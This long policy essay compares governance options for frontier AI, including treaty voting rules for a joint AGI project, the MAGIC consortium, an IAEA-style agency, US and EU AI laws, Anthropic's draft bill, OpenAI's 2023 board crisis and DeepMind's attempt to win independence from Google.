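At the start, the United States would have 52 of 67 votes, or 78%. If countries in good standing did not vote, it would keep a two-thirds majority until other countries bought more than 11 of the 23 points on offer. During that time, the only check on it in a major vote would be the founders' consent rule. It would need five of the other eight founders to agree, so any four could block a decision.

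Suppose the United States wants to deploy a new model and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany object. If the eight smaller founders own equal shares, these four have only 7.5 votes and are easily outvoted. But deployment also needs the consent of six founders, and only five have given it, so the objectors can block it. If Germany then consents, the deployment can go ahead. Even if other countries had bought all 23 remaining points and all joined the three remaining objectors, together they would have 28.6 votes out of 90, just short of what they need to block it.

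The four chip-supplying founders could therefore protect themselves by acting together, as could the four smaller members of the intelligence-sharing group. However, Forethought's draft treaty mentions only the two-thirds vote, not the founders' consent. Under that text, the United States could at first deploy a model even if every other founder objected. Anyone negotiating such a treaty for a smaller country should insist on a clause requiring the founders' consent.

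The United States could block any major decision, because the other members could never reach two-thirds without it. Forethought counts enforcing the treaty as a major decision, so the other members could not vote to punish the United States for breaking it. Starting or pausing a training run is not on the list of major decisions. Adopting a general policy on safe scaling would take two-thirds of the votes, but within that policy the United States could apparently start a run with its own 52%, and the other members could not outvote it to stop the run.

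Forethought therefore adds physical safeguards. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and leaders of all nine founding members would have access to switches that could shut down its data centres. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt each model's weights and divide them among the founders, so that using them would require the agreement of six. These measures could matter more than the votes. If each founder could use the switches alone, New Zealand could halt the project even though it could never outvote the larger members. It could also threaten to do so in an unrelated dispute, so the larger members might insist that several founders act together.

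The treaty would be temporary, as Intelsat's first agreement was. Members would negotiate a permanent one within five years of achieving general AI or by 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat's history suggests that a dominant country may accept a smaller share in the permanent agreement, but the United States had little to lose by sharing control of telephone satellites. A country that controlled the first general AI might no longer need the other members, so those members should try to get the terms they want before the project succeeds.

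### One consortium and a ban on everyone else

The most restrictive proposal, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), would make it illegal worldwide for anyone except a single organisation to train a model above a set amount of computing power. Companies could still build narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans or detect fraud. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have created a similar monopoly over dangerous nuclear activities.

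Members would order cloud-computing providers to refuse any training run above the limit. They would also keep a directory of advanced chips and stop exports to countries that had not joined or had broken the rules. Because better algorithms would let people do more with less computing power, Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the limit over time. A lower limit would cover more ordinary businesses and universities, so the ban would become harder to enforce and less popular.

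The consortium's researchers would first try to build models that were as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, and provably safe. They would then increase the models' abilities slowly, stopping if they could not prove that the next step was safe. This starting point was more practical in 2023 than it is now, because companies and the public already use much more capable models, and people have downloaded the weights of many of them. The consortium would have to either take these systems away or spend years making safe versions of far weaker ones.

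Any country could join, though Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that powerful states such as the United States and China might lead the effort. They want many countries to take part in the ban but only a few vetted people to do the most advanced research, and membership would not give a country's scientists a right to enter the laboratory. The researchers would work on computers with no internet connection, accept monitoring of their private lives and face prison for revealing secrets. Member countries would share the benefits, starting with scientific results such as new medical treatments and later including the profits from general AI.

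The secrecy is the opposite of CERN's duty to publish, but with good reason. A technique for getting the same ability from a smaller and more understandable model could also make the largest models more powerful, and an outlaw developer could use it if the consortium published it. The paper's precedent for keeping such secrets is the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak. But Klaus Fuchs and other spies still passed the bomb's design to the Soviet Union.

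The MAGIC proposal includes no budget and, more seriously, no voting rule. A country that disliked CFG's laboratory could leave and support a private company, but a member of MAGIC would have promised not to build anything comparable. That member would want to know whether it could stop the consortium from deploying a dangerous model, and whether others could deny it the benefits. With one vote per country, many small states could overrule the United States and China, which would probably refuse to join. If votes were based on money, most of the world would give up advanced AI in exchange for very little influence.

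Hausenloy and colleagues deliberately did not address whether governments would accept a moratorium. They suggested that the United States and a few other countries could begin with national bans and later combine them in a treaty. Andrea Miotti, who now runs the campaign group ControlAI, has since argued for the ban itself in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), reasoning that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. That is surely true, but a government can agree and still think its own project is the safe one.

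### A shared laboratory or an inspection agency?

Some supporters of a treaty consider all these laboratories a distraction. They would rather have an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets nuclear safety standards and inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. They think the world lacks enforcement and political will, not research. Politicians like the idea of a new laboratory that tries to catch up with the leading companies, but it would leave those companies free to take the same risks as before. A laboratory that absorbed all the leading companies would reduce the risk, but the companies and their governments are unlikely to agree to it. These supporters therefore want diplomats to start with a treaty on what nobody may build, and then appoint inspectors to verify compliance.

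The usual reply is that the world could have both, and that each would strengthen the other. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes how they might fit together. Countries would first regulate their own developers. An international agency would check those national rules, and only countries that passed could import the most advanced chips. The United States and its allies would meanwhile start a pilot project to develop AI jointly, expand it if it went well, and eventually bring the remaining projects into it. The Future of Life Institute (2024) proposes a similar plan, in which models could leave the shared laboratory only under the agency's supervision.

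Control over chips would give the agency its power. According to Belfield, many steps in making AI chips depend on only one to three companies, whereas between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control. A country that refused inspections would struggle to find another supplier. Belfield acknowledges that the plan would be much less attractive if developers could make large advances without huge numbers of chips.

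This reply is convincing for Forethought's project and for MAGIC, because both would limit what others may train and would need inspectors to detect cheating. It is less convincing for CFG's laboratory, which restricts nobody. The best argument for CFG's plan on this point is that it would fund research on tamper-resistant chip features that could help reveal how AI hardware is used. Inspectors would badly need such tools, and companies have little reason to develop them.

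But an inspection agency would be useful even without a shared laboratory. The laboratory's monopoly would need inspectors, because without them the countries that kept their promise would be at a disadvantage. If governments have the time and goodwill for only one of the two institutions, they should probably choose the agency. A laboratory would give countries something in return for accepting limits, but the agency could do that too. The IAEA both inspects its members and helps them use nuclear technology for medicine and energy, and Belfield proposes the same two roles for the AI agency.

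Nuclear history also suggests that governments can create an inspection agency before they settle a treaty. They founded the IAEA in 1957, and the treaty that made its inspections central to stopping the spread of nuclear weapons took effect only in 1970. An AI agency could likewise begin with voluntary tests and take on stronger powers if a treaty followed, though 13 years would be a long time to wait.

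### What European governments had committed to by December 2026

On 2 December 2026, seven countries launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission. *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), a statement from the French president's office, the Élysée, lists them as Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland. EFAI will combine public computing power with private investment to create a research laboratory, something close to a small version of CFG's.

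Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) reports that EFAI will be a nonprofit and that private partners have committed €800 million over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at more than €1 billion, with work expected to begin in the second quarter of 2027. The laboratory will work on frontier models, partly to make Europe less dependent on American and Chinese providers.

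A billion euros is about 3% of what CFG thinks a European laboratory needs for its first three years. The private money comes to €160 million a year, which would pay for a good research institute but not for a frontier developer. EFAI might still do valuable safety work, especially if its founders reserve part of the budget for it, as CFG recommends.

Europe has put more money into computing and industry than into a shared laboratory. In July the EU invited bids for seven "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training AI (Euronews, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies*, 2026). In September, 19 EU countries started a programme that is supposed to direct more than €10 billion into industrial AI (Krempl, *Europe's billion-euro offensive*, 2026). In October the Commission set up a scheme through which companies and foundations give scientists computing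 time, models and data. The first donors include Nvidia, Mistral and Google DeepMind (The Brussels Times, *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research*, 2026).

These programmes would help European companies and scientists use AI, but they do not require any developer to stop or slow down. Governments also present them mainly as a way to compete. At the end of the Paris summit where EFAI began, eight large European companies promised to work together on AI projects, and President Macron said he was convinced that "we can win this race" (Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*).

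## The case that structure cannot replace public regulation

None of those European programmes limits what a private developer may do, and some legal scholars think the charters of OpenAI and Anthropic do little more to limit those companies. They argue that investors, suppliers and sought-after staff can pull a company back towards profit whatever its charter says. Other critics add that even if a board resisted this pressure, a few people would still be deciding for everyone. The usual alternative is for governments to set binding rules for all developers.

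### How a company drifts back towards profit

In a 2017 paper, the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the term "amoral drift" for what they saw as the tendency of listed companies to drop costly social commitments over time. Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, first applied the idea to AI developers. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, develops the idea further.

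Hart and Zingales began with shareholders who care about society. Suppose one of them owns 100 shares in a clean company, and a bidder who plans to make it dirtier offers $10 a share above the market price, so she would gain $1,000 by selling. If the decision were hers alone, she might give up $50,000 to prevent the damage. But if her shares have a 1 in 100,000 chance of deciding the outcome, refusing is worth about 50 cents to her. She sells, and so do thousands of others who feel the same way. Directors who want to keep their jobs therefore have a reason to make the company dirtier before a bidder does.

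Founders can prevent this by taking power away from shareholders, for example with unequal voting rights or a board like a charitable foundation's. OpenAI and Anthropic both did this in some form. The Harvard chapter argues that shareholders were the wrong people to guard against, and that the greater danger comes from "superstakeholders", the employees and suppliers who hold large stakes in a company that cannot work without them.

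The process starts when a frontier developer needs expert researchers and huge amounts of computing power, which few people or companies can supply. A young company rarely has enough cash to pay what they ask, and banks seldom lend to it, so it pays partly in shares. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI followed this pattern, because much of it reportedly consisted of credits for Microsoft's cloud computing.

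Owning shares then changes what these people want. An engineer who earns only a salary would like her employer to be stable, because she could lose her job in a disaster. If she also has $10 million in stock, a delay that cuts the share price by 10% costs her $1 million. These sums are realistic. OpenAI's employees sold stock in early 2024 at a price that implied the company was worth $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier.

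Finally, staff and suppliers can do far more damage than an ordinary investor. An investor who dislikes a delay can complain or sell, but researchers can leave for a rival, and a cloud provider can withhold computing power. A board that faces this threat has to give way or risk losing the company. Later boards know this and may not resist, so the charter can lose its force without anyone amending it. The chapter's main example is Altman's return to OpenAI in 2023, though it describes its account of what happened inside the company as speculation.

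The chapter appeared when both companies were private. At Anthropic, the founders and the trust can now block the kind of takeover Hart and Zingales described, but the company still depends on its suppliers and staff.

But employees with valuable shares don't always want to make as much money as possible. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Almost without fail, he says, those companies then became more interested in the practice. Scarce staff can evidently push a developer towards caution as well as profit. His evidence is anecdotal, though, and choosing a careful employer is much easier than accepting a large loss on shares one already owns.

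### Could a company fix this itself?

The Harvard chapter considers two ways to weaken the link between shares and risk-taking. The first is to give employees more stock if the developer meets safety goals and less if it has accidents. Someone would have to measure safety, however, and a board that had already drifted from its mission could set easy targets. Such awards also typically depend on about three years of performance, and some of the dangers may take much longer to appear. The second is to delay payment until more of those dangers would have appeared, but few researchers would accept a job that paid them in 15 years.

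A developer could also sell unusual bonds to raise cash, then pay staff and suppliers with it instead of with shares. The developer would not have to repay one proposed kind of bond if it met its social goals. Another kind would convert into shares if the founders abandoned the mission, reducing everyone else's stake. Both would make mission drift more expensive for the remaining shareholders, but frontier developers need very large sums, and few investors will lend that much on these terms.

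Even a company that solved these problems would govern only itself. Researchers who think the warnings about AI are exaggerated could work for a less careful rival, and investors who agree with them could fund it. The chapter concludes that citizens who take the dangers seriously should not leave the problem to private arrangements.

Tallarita had reached a similar conclusion soon after Altman's return. He wrote that creative corporate governance "cannot be a long-term substitute for the public governance of catastrophic risks" (quoted in Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance*, 2023). He compared the controls he wanted with government controls on nuclear proliferation and biohazards.

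### A few people deciding for everyone

Suppose none of this drift happens and the directors follow their mission faithfully. A new model would speed up medical research enough to save 5,000 lives, but it carries a 0.1% risk of an accident that would kill a million people. The expected number of deaths is 1,000, so directors who simply count lives would release it. Many people would refuse that gamble, and they could reasonably do so. The directors could decide quickly without asking anyone outside the company.

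*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) objects that OpenAI and Anthropic raise billions from investors who want profits but let "self-appointed individuals" decide how much profit to give up for humanity. The title refers to the ice-cream maker, which kept an independent board to guard its social mission after Unilever bought it in 2000. That board later sued Unilever. Fried and Reiter think the tension between profit and mission at the AI companies may be unmanageable.

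Kevin Frazier, the law professor who favours international research over regulation, is more sympathetic to Anthropic's design, but he told Stokel-Walker that choosing five trustees for such consequential decisions is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Earlier trustees, not voters or customers, pick the later ones, so each new appointment is a similar gamble.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress and conceded that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed about the incentives but asked why the industry should police itself, and pointed out that the company Amodei runs was winning the race. A leader's proposal that everyone slow down may be sincere and still protect his lead.

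This objection applies at least as strongly to an ordinary company. Zuckerberg can settle the same question at Meta without answering to a foundation or a trust. Giving investors more power would please some of the people Fried and Reiter worry about, but it would not make a developer more accountable to the public. A government agency would be more accountable, because voters can remove the politicians who appoint its leaders and courts can review its decisions. Agencies also make mistakes and bow to political pressure, so the argument depends partly on how well the government would use its power.

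### What the law already demands

To meet these objections, a public authority would need binding safety duties to enforce, auditors who did not depend on the developer for information or income, and the power to stop a release. Existing laws provide some of this. Under these laws, a developer's duties depend mainly on how much computing power it uses and how much it earns, so a nonprofit, a public benefit corporation and an ordinary company of the same size have the same duties.

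California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The strictest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and publish a safety report when they release a new frontier model. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

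New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, has similar requirements but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The European Union's AI Act is stricter. It presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. A developer that offers such a model in the EU must test it, including with simulated attacks, and must reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can test a model itself and require the developer to restrict or withdraw the model.

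The penalties also differ greatly. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, which would be negligible for a frontier company. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, or $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in revenue.

SB 53 falls well short of what the critics want. Each developer writes its own framework, and the law requires no outside audit and gives no official the power to block a release. California will have a registry of AI auditors by January 2029, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. But unlike a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, neither of the new bills the article describes requires developers to build in a "kill switch".

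In Congress, the main proposal comes from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* reported that their draft would require independent safety audits and incident reports but override state laws on model development for three years. The draft would give the federal government's AI testing centre $100 million a year, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. They introduced a version of it in July 2026 as the FRONTIER Act.

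### The bill Anthropic took to Congress

Anthropic has long said it wants regulation. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to a group backing candidates who favour AI safety rules (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety*, 2026). In June it asked Congress to require independent tests of the most powerful models and to let the government block or delay dangerous ones. Quartz (2026) put the threshold at 10²⁵ operations. Anthropic also asked lawmakers not to override state rules without a "rigorous" federal law, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald.

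On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes how it would work. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check developers' models. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk.

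The Commerce Department could then ask a federal court to block the model. The department would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk that a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. No other agency could suspend a model. The bill would override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety or civil rights.

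Safety advocates were angry, partly because the bill was weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Evaluators could certify themselves, without a licence or any federal standards. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. The rule on payment would not prevent this, because an evaluator could collect its fee after a harsh report and still lose the next contract to a more lenient competitor.

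The critics also thought a court would rarely block anything. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that judges would decide every question without deferring to the government or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the bill did not require them to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

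If an evaluator concluded that a new model had a 5% chance of helping someone carry out a deadly biological attack within two years, most people would consider that far too dangerous. Under this test, though, government lawyers would have trouble persuading a judge that the attack was imminent. OpenAI's safety committee could halt one of the company's models on the same evidence without going to court, and Anthropic's directors probably could too. The bill would therefore have given public officials much less power to stop a release than a company's own board has.

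*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a statement in which Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended parts of the bill. Cimino said the damage thresholds came from California law. He argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse, but that the standard for using it must not be so high that officials never can. He promised to revise the section on state laws and said some of Amodei's newer ideas were not ready to become legal text.

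The worry about abuse is serious. Mowshowitz shares it, and describes the government's earlier action against Anthropic's model Fable 5 as ad hoc and damaging to relations with American allies. He concludes that officials need a formal power to take a model down first and argue about it in court soon afterwards. That order seems better when the harm could be irreversible, such as a model helping someone start an epidemic, because a developer can recover from a mistaken two-week suspension.

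Hashim found good points in the bill, including its rules on security and on AI systems that automate AI research. Its rigidity was harder to defend, because the Commerce Department could never have set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Once the bill had overridden the state laws, only Congress could have tightened the rules.

This episode casts some doubt on the hope that a mission will make a company reliably support strict regulation. Anthropic's trust exists for extreme events. Drafting a bill looks like everyday business, but this bill could have shaped the rules for every developer for years. Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, defends external regulation of corporate AI and warns against letting corporations undermine it (Strine 2025). A company can weaken a law through lobbying without breaking any law or violating its own charter.

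On 30 November, Amodei proposed stronger legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, place evaluators inside the companies, limit how fast AI can improve itself, and control the pace of frontier development. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, noted that the proposal met a chilly reception outside Anthropic. The principles go well beyond the October draft, but no one can tell how strict they are until Anthropic puts them into a bill.

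### What the law still leaves to directors

Defenders of company structures reply that legislation is too slow to rely on. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the Tolkien character who takes a day to say hello. The European Union's record supports him. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until August 2026. A company's board, by contrast, can respond to a new danger within days.

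Regulation also leaves many decisions to the people it regulates. Hart and Zingales argued that companies should care about more than profit partly because governments cannot regulate every externality perfectly. Montagnani and Passador (2026), writing on the AI Act, propose a duty of "AI due care", under which directors would have to understand the technology and try to anticipate its risks. Gadinis (2026) goes further in *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* and argues that corporate governance already regulates AI.

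According to *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), Delaware courts rarely second-guess an informed board, but they do ask whether directors made a sustained, good-faith effort to understand and monitor the risks. Directors who relied blindly on their experts could fail that test.

A company's structure can therefore affect how well a law works. Suppose a developer has two lawful drafts of the safety framework that California requires, and the stricter one would delay several models and cost $500 million in sales. An ordinary board would have to justify that loss as good for shareholders in the long run, while the directors of Anthropic and OpenAI Group could choose the stricter draft to benefit the public.

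A rival could still pick the looser draft and comply with the law just as fully, so Tallarita and others want regulators to set the standard themselves. But Tallarita also accepted in 2023 that good corporate governance could help during a transition to public control. Three years later, Congress was still debating what that control should look like.

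## Do the safeguards hold under commercial pressure?

Until a legislature settles that question, stopping a dangerous model in the United States will mostly depend on directors who are willing to overrule managers. Defenders of structures like OpenAI's think a clear legal power to overrule managers is enough, because a board that can dismiss the chief executive can also make him listen. Critics reply that this power is worthless if using it would wreck the company, because managers who know this can ignore the board.

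Sam Altman has conceded much of the critics' case. When a podcast host asked him in 2024 whether he trusted himself with the power that AGI would bring, he called for robust governance. He then admitted that OpenAI's board could legally fire him in November 2023 but that "in practice it didn't quite work". Elon Musk's lawyers played the clip to a jury in May 2026, according to *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* (Luciano-Adams, 2026). When OpenAI's lawyer questioned him, Altman clarified that the old board had fired him, rehired him and appointed a new board, which means that nobody had legally overruled the directors.

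### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members that autumn. Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked for the company. The other three did not work there and held no shares: Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The board governed everything OpenAI did, including its capped-profit company, and no investor had a seat on it.

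On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three independent directors dismissed Altman and removed him from the board. OpenAI (2023) said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had made it harder for the directors to do their job, but gave no examples. Chief technology officer Mira Murati became interim chief executive. Brockman lost the chairmanship but was supposed to stay at the company. He quit the same day, and three more people followed, including research director Jakub Pachocki, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023).

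Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, had no warning of Altman's firing. Gulf News' *Microsoft boss 'proud' of profit-making OpenAI investment* later reported from the trial that by Saturday morning Microsoft had set up a subsidiary to hire Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who joined them, and to buy those colleagues' OpenAI shares. That weekend the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever later testified that he opposed the idea and that the other directors were more supportive. Marketing AI Institute quotes Toner disputing that. The talks soon ended because Anthropic saw practical obstacles.

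Altman spent the weekend trying to negotiate his return, without success. The board appointed Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming company Twitch, as OpenAI's third chief executive since Friday. On Monday morning, Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team at Microsoft. Tech Monitor (2023) reported both appointments.

OpenAI's employees then published a letter calling the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI". They threatened to move to Microsoft, which they said had offered them all jobs, unless the board resigned and Altman came back. In early counts, 505 of about 700 staff had signed, including Murati and even Sutskever. By the end of Monday, 747 of 770 (97%) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI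 staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported that investors were also trying to bring Altman back and that Microsoft had signalled it would not object.

D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner held out until Tuesday and then agreed to reinstate Altman. McCauley and Toner left the board, and Bret Taylor and former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers joined D'Angelo on it.

### Why the board gave in

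The employees had money at stake. They had been preparing to sell some of their shares to outside investors, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt. The sale went ahead in early 2024 at the $80 billion valuation.

An engineer who expected to sell $3 million of shares could lose all of it if she resigned in protest and OpenAI collapsed. But if Microsoft bought her shares at the same price, she could leave with the $3 million and do the same research for the same boss. It isn't clear how many employees knew that Microsoft planned to buy their shares, but the plan would have made leaving much less financially risky. One co-founder estimated that the plan would cost Microsoft about $25 billion. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reported that Nadella acknowledged offering up to $29 billion.

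The number of signatures probably overstates how many people would have left, because signing such a letter is easy when nearly everyone else has signed. Staff warned that they would leave "imminently" unless the whole board resigned and Altman returned, but they also wrote that they "may choose to resign" (City A.M., *OpenAI employees threaten mass exodus unless board resigns*). Not every signature showed confidence in Altman. Sutskever, who had voted to remove him three days earlier, testified that he signed to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Still, the board could not safely test the threat, because losing even a third of the researchers might have crippled OpenAI.

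Microsoft's offer also changed what the directors could achieve by holding out. Toner testified that it "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission, according to California Insider's *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership With OpenAI*. If the staff moved to Microsoft, they could continue the same work at an ordinary company, and the nonprofit would control only what remained of OpenAI. Directors who cared only about how AGI turned out could reasonably prefer to give in, even if they still distrusted Altman, because a nonprofit board would then still control a working laboratory.

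After OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, the company's executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if he did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, from October 2025, records his sworn recollection of director Helen Toner saying in effect that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that these were not among them.

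Toner's answer is defensible, though it sounds alarming, because a charity whose purpose is to benefit humanity should be willing to close a laboratory that is doing more harm than good. But the board could not close OpenAI's laboratory, because the researchers, who were the most valuable part of OpenAI, were free to go to Microsoft.

Nadella denied demanding Altman's reinstatement, but he had good reason to want it. According to GeekWire, he testified that Microsoft could not afford to build separate supercomputers for itself and OpenAI, so it had diverted computing power from its own AI teams and now depended heavily on OpenAI's technology. This dependence fits the Harvard Law Review chapter's theory of superstakeholders. Toner's testimony supports one important part of the chapter's account of the crisis, but it does not show how much money mattered to the staff compared with loyalty to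 Altman or anger at a board that had explained little.

### What witnesses said under oath

Most of the people involved testified in 2026 in Musk's lawsuit, which accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. Their testimony suggests that the board was weak well before the staff revolted.

Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year. In his deposition he said he had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened only after several directors had left for other reasons. The board had the legal power to dismiss its chief executive by majority vote all along, but for much of that time nobody could have gathered the votes. Nine of the OpenAI Foundation's eleven directors now also sit on the company's board, so a future director who wants to remove the chief executive might have to wait even longer for a majority.

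Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo at the independent directors' request and began it by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He sent it as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati. Sutskever did not check her account with the colleagues it mentioned, and told the lawyers he had not thought to. He now thinks the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced.

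Murati herself gave similar testimony, describing Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). But in November 2023 she had signed the letter demanding his return. The directors had a well-placed witness whose complaints they could have investigated openly, and they fired Altman before securing her public support.

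They may also have lacked anyone to investigate for them. The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become the next IBM* reports that Nadella knew of no full-time employees of the nonprofit before March 2026. He may have been poorly informed, but a board without its own staff has to get nearly all its information from the managers it is supposed to oversee.

Toner's most striking example was that the board learned about the launch of ChatGPT from social media (Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*). McCauley testified that she had been cautiously optimistic about a structure built to resist investors, but that it needed executives who kept the board informed. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). In 2025, California secured the right of the OpenAI safety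 committee's chair to attend the company's board meetings. This right matters more than it might appear, because directors can't stop a release they haven't heard about.

Altman told the jury that he had not tried to deceive the board and that he was an honest businessman. The jury did not have to decide whether to believe him, because it found on 18 May that Musk had sued too late (Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026)). The accusations about Altman's conduct therefore remain contested evidence from a lawsuit in which both sides had a lot to gain.

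### A fight about trust more than safety

After Altman's return, a committee of Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Stokel-Walker recalls that the review concluded that a breakdown in trust, not a concern about AI safety, had led to the dismissal. It is reasonable to be a little wary of this finding because Taylor and Summers had joined the board as part of the settlement that brought Altman back. But Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt their independence, and Toner similarly attributed the dismissal to a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight.

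One dispute touched on safety. Musk's lawyers argued that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told colleagues that it did not need one. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid to testify, said no board should accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. But his opinion assumed that the allegation was true. Sutskever had included the episode in his memo but admitted in his deposition that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review.

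The crisis is therefore good evidence about whether the board could remove a popular chief executive, but weak evidence about whether it could have delayed a dangerous model. Suppose the directors had kept Altman in his job, published tests showing that a new model could help people make a virus, and ordered a three-month delay. The staff would have had far less reason to revolt, because some would have agreed with the directors and most would have expected to sell their shares a few months later. Microsoft would also have found it awkward to hire researchers to release the model sooner.

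A more experienced board might have interviewed witnesses, warned Microsoft and prepared a detailed explanation for employees before the dismissal. Sutskever had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way, a serious misjudgement for someone who worked with them every day.

There are also reasons to doubt that the safeguards will hold. OpenAI is now trying to raise money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, roughly 16 times its valuation in the early 2024 share sale, so delaying a release could cost its owners much more than it could have then. Managers who want to release a model could also dispute the tests. The directors would then need the staff to believe them over Altman, and the 2023 board could not have persuaded the staff to do that.

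The old board's defeat also changed who would make later decisions. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried the new directors had less safety experience than the ones they replaced. In 2024 OpenAI dissolved her team, which studied how to prepare for AGI, and another that worked on controlling very capable AI. That year its leaders also proposed ending the nonprofit's control of the business. The old board might have made the same choices, but directors who use their strongest power and fail may lose the chance to use their other powers.

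### DeepMind asks Google for independence

DeepMind's founders tried to get a safeguard after they had sold their company. Google bought the London AI laboratory in 2014 and covered its large losses. DeepMind's leaders then negotiated for years for more independence. According to a Wall Street Journal investigation described by The Verge Today, one of their ideas was to give DeepMind the legal structure of a nonprofit, because they thought no single company should control the powerful AI they were trying to build. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) reported that they also suggested a partial spin-out.

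Google ended the talks in April 2021. It told DeepMind that the nonprofit idea made no sense after Google had invested so much money, according to a passage quoted in the forum post *DeepMind and Google Brain are merging*. An ethics board would review DeepMind's work, but most of its members would be Google executives. The board might catch an obvious mistake, but its members would cost their own employer money if they blocked a profitable product. In 2023 Google combined DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI lab, under DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis.

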